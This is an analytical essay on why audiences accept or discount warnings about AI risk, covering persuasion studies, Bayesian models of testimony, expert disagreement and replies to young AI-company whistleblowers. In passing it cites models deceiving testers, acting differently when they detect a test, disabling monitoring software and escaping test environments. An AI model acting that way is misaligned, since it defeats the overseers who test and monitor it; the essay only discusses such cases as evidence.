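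In Gallup's data, Republicans trust businesses with AI more than other Americans do, so distrust of business does not easily explain conservatives' reaction in the first round. People who expect companies to use AI responsibly may find a catastrophe implausible whoever predicts it. Some participants may also have suspected that the executives were advertising their products. Participants also rejected many of the claims in a rival script about AI's benefits for health, food production and the economy.

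The test gives some reason to think that an event persuades better than a list of worried people, but it was not a controlled comparison, because the second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their scores, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was. Participants still had to trust whoever had reported the incident, though that is probably easier than trusting a prediction.

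### Extinction, jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

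Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Within the jobs and children themes, describing a risk worked better than saying many people agreed about it. Engagious found something similar, since an appeal to consensus and a list of worried executives both ask listeners to rely on other people's judgment.

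Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public, but their method cannot show that, because when people have to choose between messages, one theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one pulled down the average for mental health. The results do suggest that a campaign with room for one sentence should probably use it on jobs or children.

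With more time, people can change their minds about extinction itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed without restrictions rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their views more.

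The two results are compatible because one test compared short messages as reasons to act, while the other measured belief before and after a full discussion. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend and started with a high estimate, so other people might have changed their estimates less. The whole audience heard the same speakers, so the survey cannot show how much the change depended on who was speaking.

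### A scientist and a journalist

One large experiment varied the messenger. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave short texts about AI and the environment to a representative sample of Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Each version came from a scientist for some readers and from a news outlet for others. A control group read nothing. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, 2,142 people remained.

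In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the control group averaged 8.5. A positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. A negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. The study found a difference between the messengers on only one of many outcomes, how much people preferred an AI-enabled fridge after reading the positive text. With that many comparisons, one difference could easily be due to chance.

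The negative text was only about energy and emissions, but it also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points. A specific, checkable claim can apparently affect much broader views about AI.

Messengers may still matter for AI risk despite this result. The journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had a scientist's authority behind them. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labeling a policy message as AI-written made little difference, but those messages also drew on experts. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to include two expert sources and a quotation from an expert in every message. The message against geoengineering, for instance, quoted the climate scientist Alan Robock, so readers who distrusted an AI author could still rely on him. Much of Coxon's thread, by contrast, depended on his own word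 about what he had seen and heard, so his identity could matter more.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

No published experiment appears to have given people the same argument about AI risk while varying the author's age, employer or affiliation. The closest studies varied the text instead. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read about AI systems described in human-like or more neutral language. Another group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to see how different safety arguments changed their views.

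An experiment about scientists in other fields offers a partial model. *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) reports that in March 2020, 1,005 US adults saw pairs of fictional scientists and chose which they would want to advise their local government. The scientists differed at random in sex, race, field and employer (a university, the government or industry), and sometimes in political party. Because all these details varied at once, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. Party and professional characteristics stood out as influences. The experiment did not vary age. The scientists also made no argument, so it measured preferences for people and not persuasion.

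A researcher could combine this approach with a real warning. Participants would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, read a one-page argument attributed to a fictional author, and then estimate the chance again. The author would be described as 27 or 57 years old, and as a current employee of an AI company, a former employee or a university researcher. For some participants, the author's biography would also mention funding from an effective altruist organisation. One group would read the argument with no author named, and another would read something unrelated, to show how much estimates change without any argument.

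Questions about trust should come last so that they don't draw attention to the author. Researchers could then check whether the authors participants called untrustworthy also failed to persuade them. Other participants should read an equally strong argument, from the same set of authors, that the danger is exaggerated. If readers discounted a 27-year-old's warning but accepted a 27-year-old's reassurance, they would be using age as an excuse to reject a conclusion they disliked.

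This would need a large sample. If answers varied about as much as they did for Gallegos and colleagues, a study would need roughly 900 people for each of two kinds of author to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between them on a 100-point scale. Testing whether the author matters more when the evidence is mixed would take about four times as many people in total, around 7,400. That is still fewer than the roughly 10,000 people in the five-country survey described by Trippenbach and colleagues.

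## How much a speaker's identity should count as evidence

Listeners at least sometimes respond to who is speaking, and probability theory gives a fairly precise answer about whether they should. A warning is evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the speaker is to notice and report a real danger, compared with how likely they are to give the same warning when there is none. A fact about the speaker matters only if it bears on one of these likelihoods.

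### The arithmetic of a warning

Bayes' theorem is the rule for how far new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. In this form, the rule is:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would give it if the claim is false.

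Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will lose control of a powerful AI system within ten years. A researcher then warns that this will happen. The legislator believes the researcher had an 80% chance of giving this warning if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, so the legislator should now put the chance of losing control at about 31%.

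A second researcher would also give the warning with probability 0.8 if the risk is real, but with probability 0.7 if it is not, perhaps because she has predicted disaster from every new technology for years. Her likelihood ratio is only 1.14, so her warning raises the chance that the risk is real from 10% to about 11%.

In 1,000 situations like this one, the risk would be real in 100, and each researcher would warn of it in 80 of those. In the other 900, the first researcher would raise 180 false alarms and the second 630. So 80 of the first researcher's 260 warnings would be correct, compared with 80 of the second's 710.

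Both researchers are equally good at noticing a real danger, so their warnings differ in weight only because their rates of false alarms differ. People tend to overlook this because they ask only whether they would expect to hear the warning if the danger were real. A researcher's silence is also evidence. If the second researcher unexpectedly said nothing, the legislator's estimate should fall from 10% to about 7%, a bigger change than her warning would have caused.

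The legislator had to guess these probabilities and start from some estimate of the risk. Someone who started at 1% would reach only 4% after hearing the first researcher, so two people can agree completely about a speaker and still disagree about the danger.

The calculation is still useful because it makes clear what a speaker's critics have to show. Jacob Coxon's age is relevant only if 27-year-olds in his position raise more false alarms, or miss more real dangers, than older people in the same position. A listener who lowers the ratio out of prejudice commits what philosophers call testimonial injustice.

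### Expertise, honesty and bias

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a person nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The listener can reasonably believe the descriptions until they look up and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A blindfolded speaker would have said much the same things whatever had driven past, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the descriptions provide almost no evidence about the cars.

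Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, developed a way to model evidence from scientific instruments that may not work properly. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe the version for human speakers. The speaker is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener does not know which. A reliable speaker always reports the truth. An unreliable one asserts the claim with some fixed probability, whether or not it is true. If r is the probability that the speaker is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable speaker would give the warning, the likelihood ratio is:

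(r + (1 − r) × a) ÷ ((1 − r) × a)

The legislator's first researcher fits this formula with r = 0.6 and a = 0.5. She has a 60% chance of being reliable, and if she isn't, her answer is no more informative than a coin toss. The second researcher fits it with r = 0.1 and a = 0.78, so she is less likely to be reliable and more likely to sound the alarm if she isn't. Real people are neither infallible nor random, but Merdes and colleagues consider the model plausible as a minimal picture of a stranger, since the listener usually knows little about why a stranger might be wrong.

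Reliability combines two of the qualities that make up epistemic trust, knowing the truth and being willing to tell it. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, model expertise and trustworthiness separately. Suppose a researcher forms the right view nine times in ten and reports it honestly nine times in ten, otherwise saying the opposite. The likelihood ratio of her warning is about 4.6. If either rate fell to one in two, the ratio would be exactly 1, however high the other rate was. In two experiments by Harris and colleagues, the model broadly matched people's ratings of how convincing an expert's claim was.

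Some speakers lean towards one answer rather than being simply ignorant or dishonest. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) gives the example of a politician who has repeatedly defended her party's disastrous policies. If the party then had a successful policy, a listener who saw her only as unreliable would expect her to be wrong about that too, but she would correctly praise it because it is her party's.

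In one model of biased testimony, the more biased a speaker is, the less their testimony depends on the truth. A statement that goes against the speaker's bias is therefore much stronger evidence than one that fits it. For example, an expert might be right nine times in ten when impartial, but have a 50% chance of saying whatever suits their side. If their side gains from alarm, their warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raises a 10% estimate of the risk to 16%. If their side gains from reassurance, the same warning has a ratio of 9 and raises the estimate to 50%. For an AI company employee, it is hard to decide whether the bias is toward alarm or reassurance.

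Young and de‐Wit tested the model on British participants, who read short dialogues about a fictional country's policies and judged what one of the characters should believe. The sources included a construction worker and the head of a policy research institute, with or without a party allegiance. The model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments about the policies at 0.61 in the first study and 0.51 in the second. It was much worse at predicting how participants would revise their view of a source's bias, with a correlation of 0.16. People seem to understand reasonably well how to discount a bias they already know about, but how they detect one seems less predictable.

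Critics who call AI companies' warnings advertising are also limited in what they can infer from the companies' bias. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and listeners should not change their estimate of the danger. Lowering it would make sense only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger, which is a much stronger accusation.

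Some models allow a speaker's claim to count as evidence that the opposite is true. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer whose recommendation of one of two cars counts in favour of the other. It also reports that simulated groups whose members can judge each other this way typically split into opposing camps.

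### Evidence that the speaker reports

Speakers usually give reasons for their conclusions. If a listener cannot check those reasons, doubts about the speaker limit how much even excellent evidence can support the conclusion. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) show in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the reliability of the source and the strength of the evidence combine into a single likelihood ratio, which has a ceiling unless the source is fully reliable.

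The ceiling for the legislator's first researcher is 4, meaning that her word alone can at most quadruple the legislator's odds. Suppose she says she has seen an internal test that proves the company will lose control of its models. There is a 40% chance that she is unreliable, and if she is, a 50% chance that she would say this whether or not it was true. However conclusive the test she describes, her claim can raise the legislator's probability from 10% to no more than 31%. A copy of the results might raise it further, because the legislator could show it to someone else.

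Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people combine source and evidence in roughly this way. In the first, 97 sixth-form students read dialogues in which, for example, someone claimed that a drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. When strong evidence came from a reliable source, the students' ratings were higher than adding the separate effects of source and evidence would predict.

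In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates read about an energy drink called Fizz in either a consumer watchdog's report or a junk email. The source made no significant difference when the evidence was strong, such as figures from scientific tests, or very weak, such as the claim that the bubbles tingle. It did matter when the evidence was of middling strength, in this case endorsements by athletes. Chaiken and Maheswaran found a similar result in their answering-machine experiment and attributed it to biased thinking. Hahn and colleagues' account suggests that at least some of this influence is reasonable, because middling evidence leaves the most room for the source to matter.

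### How a warning changes trust in the speaker

So far, the listener's opinion of the speaker has stayed fixed, but a surprising claim is also evidence about the person who makes it. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the listener uses the same warning to update beliefs about both the risk and the speaker's reliability. The legislator who started at 10% should now put the risk at 31%, but should also lower the estimated chance that the first researcher is reliable from 60% to 23%.

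By contrast, a colleague who already thought the risk 70% likely would raise their estimate to 90% after hearing the same warning, and their trust in the researcher would rise from 60% to 68%. If she then made an unrelated claim that both listeners had thought 50% likely, the legislator's estimate would rise to 62% and the colleague's to 84%. Their estimates would differ even though they started with the same trust in her, heard the same statements, and made no mistakes in reasoning.

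People seem to revise their trust in this way. Collins and colleagues gave participants expected or unexpected claims from more or less reliable sources. In one example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict said that valium was one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants adjusted their view of the source based on how expected the claim was, and their view of the claim based on who made it.

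It follows that some people distrust those who warn about AI because they disbelieve the warning. A survey that finds distrust and disbelief together therefore does not by itself show that distrust causes disbelief. This effect also suggests that a speaker might gain trust by starting with claims the audience already finds plausible, although a dishonest speaker could do the same.

This reasoning risks being circular, since the listener uses a claim to judge the speaker and the speaker to judge the claim. Merdes and colleagues ran simulations of this model and a more complex one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, and concluded that neither explains how a listener can get started without some independent reason for trust, such as a basis for the legislator's initial 60%.

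An implausible claim can be more convincing than a plausible one if several people make it independently. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose a model escaped its developers' control during one of 100 test runs, and two employees who have never spoken to each other both name run 83. If each has a 60% chance of being reliable and would otherwise name a run at random, the chance that they are right is over 99%. With only two runs to choose from, it would be 94%, even though each run would have been far more likely at the start. This is because unreliable people rarely give the same unlikely detail by accident. Two employees who both say that things are getting dangerous provide much less evidence, even if they have never met, because people can easily say that for other reasons.

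### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

All of this concerns claims that the listener accepts or rejects on the speaker's word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, argued that the speaker's identity matters much less when the listener can examine the full argument. His essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, published on 14 December 2007, compares a famous geologist with a 14-year-old who has a long arrest record. If each makes a surprising statement about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then give full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist has little advantage left.

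The reason is the order in which one thing leads to another:

the claim is true → there is good evidence for it → experts come to believe it

An expert's belief tells a listener about the truth only by way of the evidence in the middle. A listener who already has all the evidence learns nothing more from the fact that it convinced an expert. In the terms of probability theory, the truth and the expert's belief are conditionally independent given the evidence:

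P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

Here P stands for probability, and the vertical line means "given". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate, so the sprinkler "screens off" the time of day.

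People who know what the experts think can therefore still learn a lot from hearing the argument, but once they fully understand it, expert opinion adds little. On this view, anyone who has followed all of Coxon's reasoning and found it sound doesn't need to consider his age, employer or friends.

Yudkowsky does not claim that this ever happens perfectly. He accepts that better authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and that judging a single step of an argument may take decades of experience. He would give a statement about probability slightly more weight if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself, but he thinks a strong argument can easily outweigh that advantage. These exceptions matter more in some subjects than in others, and they matter a lot for AI risk.

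### When the speaker still matters

Screening off requires the listener to know how good the argument is, but a layperson usually has only an impression. Suppose the legislator can tell a sound technical argument from an unsound one 60% of the time. Finding the argument sound has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises an estimate of 10% to 14%. If the first researcher, with her ratio of 4, also believes the conclusion, and her mistakes are unrelated to the legislator's, the combined ratio is 6 and the estimate should be 40%. In this case, the speaker's judgment deserves more weight than the listener's reading of the argument. People are poor at recognising when they are in this position, because a technical argument can feel clear to someone who has missed the difficult part.

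The listener also has to know whether the evidence is complete. A speaker who reports ten cases of a model deceiving its testers may have chosen them from fifty tests or from five million. The argument looks the same either way, so the listener has to judge whether the speaker is honest and thorough enough to have mentioned the other results.

News coverage selects evidence even when every speaker is honest. A company might have 1,000 employees, each of whom would resign with a public warning with probability 1% if the danger is real and 0.1% if it is not. A warning from one employee chosen in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the estimated probability that the danger is real from 10% to 53%. But the public hears about whichever employee resigns. With 1,000 people, at least one such resignation is almost certain if the danger is real and 63% likely if it is not. For someone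 who hears only that an employee has resigned with a warning, the ratio is about 1.6 and the estimate should rise from 10% to 15%. They would learn much more from knowing how many employees had resigned and how many had stayed and disagreed.

Sometimes the missing evidence does not exist yet because nobody has worked out the opposing arguments, so a reader could check every step of the published case without finding the gap. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of Yudkowsky's forecasts, gives the example of fast take-off, the idea that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. It argues that high confidence in this idea was unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s because supporters had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When other people later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of readers became significantly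 more sympathetic to that view.

Another exception is private knowledge, such as Coxon's reports of what executives say behind closed doors. This exception doesn't extend to the speaker's conclusions. Coxon's job adds weight to his report that people are under pressure to race, but much less to his claim that this pressure forces them to cut corners. That claim is an inference about competition, which an economist or a historian of aviation could assess as well as he can.

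The remaining difficulty is that a clever person can make a false case look as good as a true one. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, and the same happened with the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he should stop letting arguments about it change his mind.

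If Alexander would find the case equally convincing whether it was true or false, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his earlier belief. He uses "learned helplessness", a psychologist's term for giving up after repeated failure, partly as praise. He thinks many people who seem unable to follow an argument to its conclusion have sensibly learned not to try. Even the cleverest people he knows decline to live by certain philosophical arguments that none of them can refute.

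The legislator has good reason to take this seriously, because people who have spent years arguing about AI risk will usually win an argument with someone who first met the subject last week, whichever side they are on. Persuasive text is also easy to produce now, as the messages GPT-4o wrote for Gallegos and colleagues showed.

As a general policy, though, Alexander's response has serious drawbacks. Someone who followed it everywhere could never learn that they were wrong about anything important. It also gives no reason to favour reassurance over alarm, since a skilled speaker can make either convincing. And it tells people to keep their earlier belief, which is reasonable in ancient history, where historians have a settled view, but there is no settled view of superhuman AI. A legislator who ignores all arguments about it is left with a first impression, which may come from films.

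The policy makes most sense for long chains of abstract reasoning that nobody can test along the way. Parts of the AI debate rely on such reasoning, including the claim that a superhuman system would seek power. But researchers can measure whether models behave differently when they detect a test, and a listener who distrusts their own judgment of arguments can still ask for the measurements.

### Choosing between rival experts

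When the argument alone cannot settle the matter, listeners are back to judging people, and in AI they usually have to choose between experts who disagree. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions on the subject that they trust enough to use, and must decide which expert to believe while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how they deal with the other's
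- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman accepts that novices can rarely judge the arguments directly, because many of the premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and may reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise. He warns against relying on how quickly or smoothly someone replies, since practice in debating can also make replies quick and smooth.

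This kind of evidence is still available in debates about AI when the two sides answer each other at length. Much of the public debate happens in posts and short interviews, where neither side has to answer objections. A legislator could help by asking each expert to reply in writing to the other's best objection.

Agreement from other experts is less helpful. Goldman shows that another expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert would have been at least somewhat less likely to agree if the claim were false, and people who learned their views from the same few thinkers may not meet that condition. Well-informed people also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a novice who counted experts would still find them divided.

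Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that the holder knows the accepted methods and facts. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how models work. But no university or professional body has an accepted method for forecasting what superhuman systems would do, so a credential is weak evidence that someone can make such forecasts well.

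Novices can often find out about experts' interests, and Goldman thinks they should take them into account. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies choose to study their more promising drugs. But interests help a novice choose between two sides only if they affect one side more than the other. In AI, the people with the best access to evidence mostly work for the companies, and many of their critics depend on funders who are already worried about the risk. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what novices should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which of them are, and suspects that this is the usual situation. The likelihood ratio partly solves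 this problem, because a statement against the speaker's own interest keeps its value as evidence even when everyone has interests.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see whether the astronomer was right. A novice can thus confirm that someone has expertise without acquiring any. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, but people who make such forecasts also predict AI progress over the next year or two, and others can check those predictions when the time comes.

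Some philosophers doubt that this approach works. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that novices are unlikely to settle expert disputes by assessing the issue themselves, but questions whether assessing the experts reliably leads them to better justified judgments. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi questions the value of expert opinion, citing evidence that expert judgments made under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases.

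Mizrahi's objection is stronger against forecasts than against reports. An engineer's estimate of the chance of human extinction is a judgment under uncertainty of the relevant kind, whereas the same engineer's report that a model disabled its monitoring software last Tuesday is not. A novice could reasonably give the report a high likelihood ratio and the estimate a low one.

### When an attack on the speaker is fair

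Critical thinking textbooks traditionally list the ad hominem argument, an attack on the person instead of the argument, as a fallacy. Collins and colleagues note that even within that tradition, people increasingly accept that such arguments are sometimes reasonable. One reason is that appeals to experts are so common. If "a leading researcher says so" is a reason to believe something, then facts about the researcher must be able to weaken that reason.

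Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats an appeal to expert opinion as a provisional argument. Whether to accept it depends on the answers to six critical questions: how much the expert knows, whether the claim falls within their field, what exactly they said, whether they are personally trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence supports the claim. Asking whether Coxon's work on pretraining qualifies him to judge progress in alignment is not fallacious, because it is one of these questions.

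Whether a criticism of the speaker is fair depends on the claim it answers. "He had only been there a few weeks" is a fair reply to Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic privately believe, because that account rests on his word and his opportunity to hear them. It doesn't answer his argument that competition leads to cut corners, which would be just as good or bad if an anonymous stranger had made it. Coxon's seven posts contain both testimony and argument, so the same criticism can be a fair reply to one sentence and irrelevant to the next.

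Even a fair attack on a speaker proves less than people often suppose. Like the charge that companies' warnings are advertising, it can take away a warning's weight, but having a motive to give a warning does not make the warning false.

The genetic fallacy is the related error of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. The daydream is a poor reason to believe in the ring, but it is no reason to doubt it either, since chemists have confirmed the structure by other means. People sometimes dismiss AI risk because the idea began in science fiction or on internet forums. This is a good objection to someone who believes in the risk only because everyone on a forum does, since the forum might have reached the same view whether or not it was true. But it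 has no force against evidence that models have broken out of their test environments.

It can be unwise to use facts about a speaker even when they are relevant. Courts sometimes tell jurors to disregard a witness's bad character because the rules of evidence exclude it, even though it may well bear on whether the witness is telling the truth. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (Bhatai and Oaksford, 2015) started from the intuition that such information affects jurors' beliefs anyway, and examined whether it does. A legislative committee might want a similar rule for a different reason. Members who know that a witness is 27, or belongs to an unpopular movement, may let that affect how they judge the parts of the testimony they could have checked for themselves. They would avoid this by reading the argument before learning who wrote it, and could then ask about the author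 wherever the argument depends on the author's word.

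## Age and formal credentials

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of AI. He was in his early twenties and had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment project, which sought ways to control AI more capable than people. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at complex knowledge work, could arrive by 2027. He expected superintelligence to follow before the end of the decade, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Some of the people who replied discussed his youth rather than his argument.

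### Two replies to *Situational Awareness*

The pseudonymous critic IridiumEagle began *Situational Blindness* with the sentence "Leopold Aschenbrenner is a young man" and then described his "barely contained breathless enthusiasm". Neither remark contains any information about AI, but most of the reply deals with what Aschenbrenner wrote. For example, IridiumEagle argues that he ignored how society would react to the rapid change he predicted, that military-grade secrecy would make the world less safe, and that his foreign policy would unite other countries against the US.

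In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) mentioned that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, but spent nearly all of the article on the argument. Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-2, a 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and extended the trend. Kannegieter objected that this relied on four "leaps of faith": that GPT-4 was comparable to a high-school student, that models can reason, that developers would not run short of good training data, and that they would stop models from making things up.

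Kannegieter gave evidence for each point. The best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles, where people averaged 84%, and Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination", the usual term for a model's fabrications, only once. Kannegieter also accepted that the companies might have solved these problems in secret and asked them to publish the results if they had, which is a reasonable reply to an insider who appeals to private knowledge.

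Some of Kannegieter's evidence soon went out of date. In December 2024, less than five months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a version of the same puzzles using a very large amount of computing power. His statement that language models "can't reason" is now hard to defend, but it was specific enough for readers to find out that it was wrong. The remark about a young man contained nothing similar that they could check.

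Readers who judge a forecast by its content can also accept one part and reject another. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* looks back at the essay's predictions and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Readers who trusted the whole essay less because of its author's age would have discounted the stronger predictions as much as the weaker ones.

### "Experience, wisdom, or credentials"

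The warnings of September 2026 drew similar replies. The technology journalist Karl Bode wrote that people were predicting extinction "without the experience, wisdom, or credentials to actually make" the claim. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) gave Jacob Coxon's age as 27, said Coxon had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months", and introduced Evan Hubinger only as "another 29-year-old Anthropic researcher".

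These details leave out Coxon's years at OpenAI, so Bode's readers would underestimate his experience. They also leave out Hubinger's senior post and Hubinger's published research since 2019 on how trained models might acquire unintended goals. By contrast, the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) says Coxon quit over what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", as if he had spent all that time at Anthropic, so its readers would overestimate how well he knew the company he was leaving.

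Bode also objected to the content, writing that there is no evidence that software is about to gain full human awareness and kill everyone. But Coxon and Hubinger were warning about very capable systems, and a system does not need to be aware to break into a computer network. Bode himself calls fear of automated hacking "broadly authentic". If he is right that the extinction claim lacks evidence, that is enough reason to reject it, whatever the age of the people making it.

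Miranda Devine, a columnist at the New York Post, compared Coxon with Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner who began her school strike at 15. Both are young and alarmed, but they relied on different kinds of support. Thunberg told the US Congress in 2019 to listen to scientists rather than to her, and anyone who doubted her could read the scientific reports she cited. Coxon described things he had seen at work and added his own forecast. Comparing them by age leaves out that Coxon had far more first-hand knowledge of his subject than Thunberg had of hers, but much less scientific agreement behind his conclusion.

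### When the speaker has every credential

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree and did not attend high school, but he is 47 and has been writing about AI for more than 25 years, so critics cannot easily call him inexperienced. His lack of a degree is weak evidence against his reliability, because people who teach themselves are more likely to have gaps in their knowledge that nobody has pointed out. Critics who have read his arguments need this evidence less, since they can look for the gaps directly. Yudkowsky had an obvious interest in arguing that a good argument makes its author's authority irrelevant, but if he is right, that interest is also irrelevant to whether his argument is good.

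A lack of credentials does not seem to be the main obstacle to AI risk arguments being taken seriously, since warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have not settled the debate. Both have said that AI could lead to human extinction. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

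Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI soon becoming powerful enough to threaten people was "complete B.S." A listener who goes by credentials has no way to choose between him and his fellow winners. Critics of Hinton also bring up his advice in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. When Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called his warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour". She complained that he had not supported younger colleagues who had taken risks to speak out earlier.

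Coxon's critics say he is too young to know, and Whittaker complained that Hinton had spoken up too late. Different people made these complaints, so they don't prove that anyone is insincere. Someone could also consistently reject both warnings because they think the evidence is poor. But listeners can test themselves by asking whether they would believe Coxon's warning if it came from Hinton. If they would not, Coxon's lack of credentials is not their real reason for rejecting it.

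### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an author's standing affects expert readers. Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Google Scholar listed about 54,000 citations for Smith's work and 42 for Inoua's. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper.

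The main comparison used 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before seeing any author's name. Each then received the same manuscript with only Inoua, only Smith, or no author named.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

If a journal used two independent reviewers and rejected the paper when either recommended rejection, the paper would have avoided rejection about 12% of the time under Inoua's name, 27% with no name, and 60% under Smith's.

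Smith's reputation could reasonably reassure reviewers about things they could not check, such as whether the authors had handled their data carefully. But reviewers who saw his name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate, which they could judge from the paper itself. Huber and colleagues attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves impressions of others. Reviewers had nothing to gain by flattering Smith, since their identities were hidden from the authors.

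Nearly half of the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject the paper, so its quality was open to dispute. Chaiken and Maheswaran had found that careful readers rely on the source when quality is unclear, and these reviewers were professionals judging work in or near their own field. Reviewers with more citations were no less affected by the name.

The experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors, and few speakers are as eminent as a Nobel laureate. The two names may also have suggested different ethnic backgrounds, which could explain some of the gap. In another part of the experiment, some reviewers learned Inoua's name in the invitation, and those who still agreed to review the paper judged it less harshly. A speaker without credentials may also get a fairer hearing from people who have chosen to listen.

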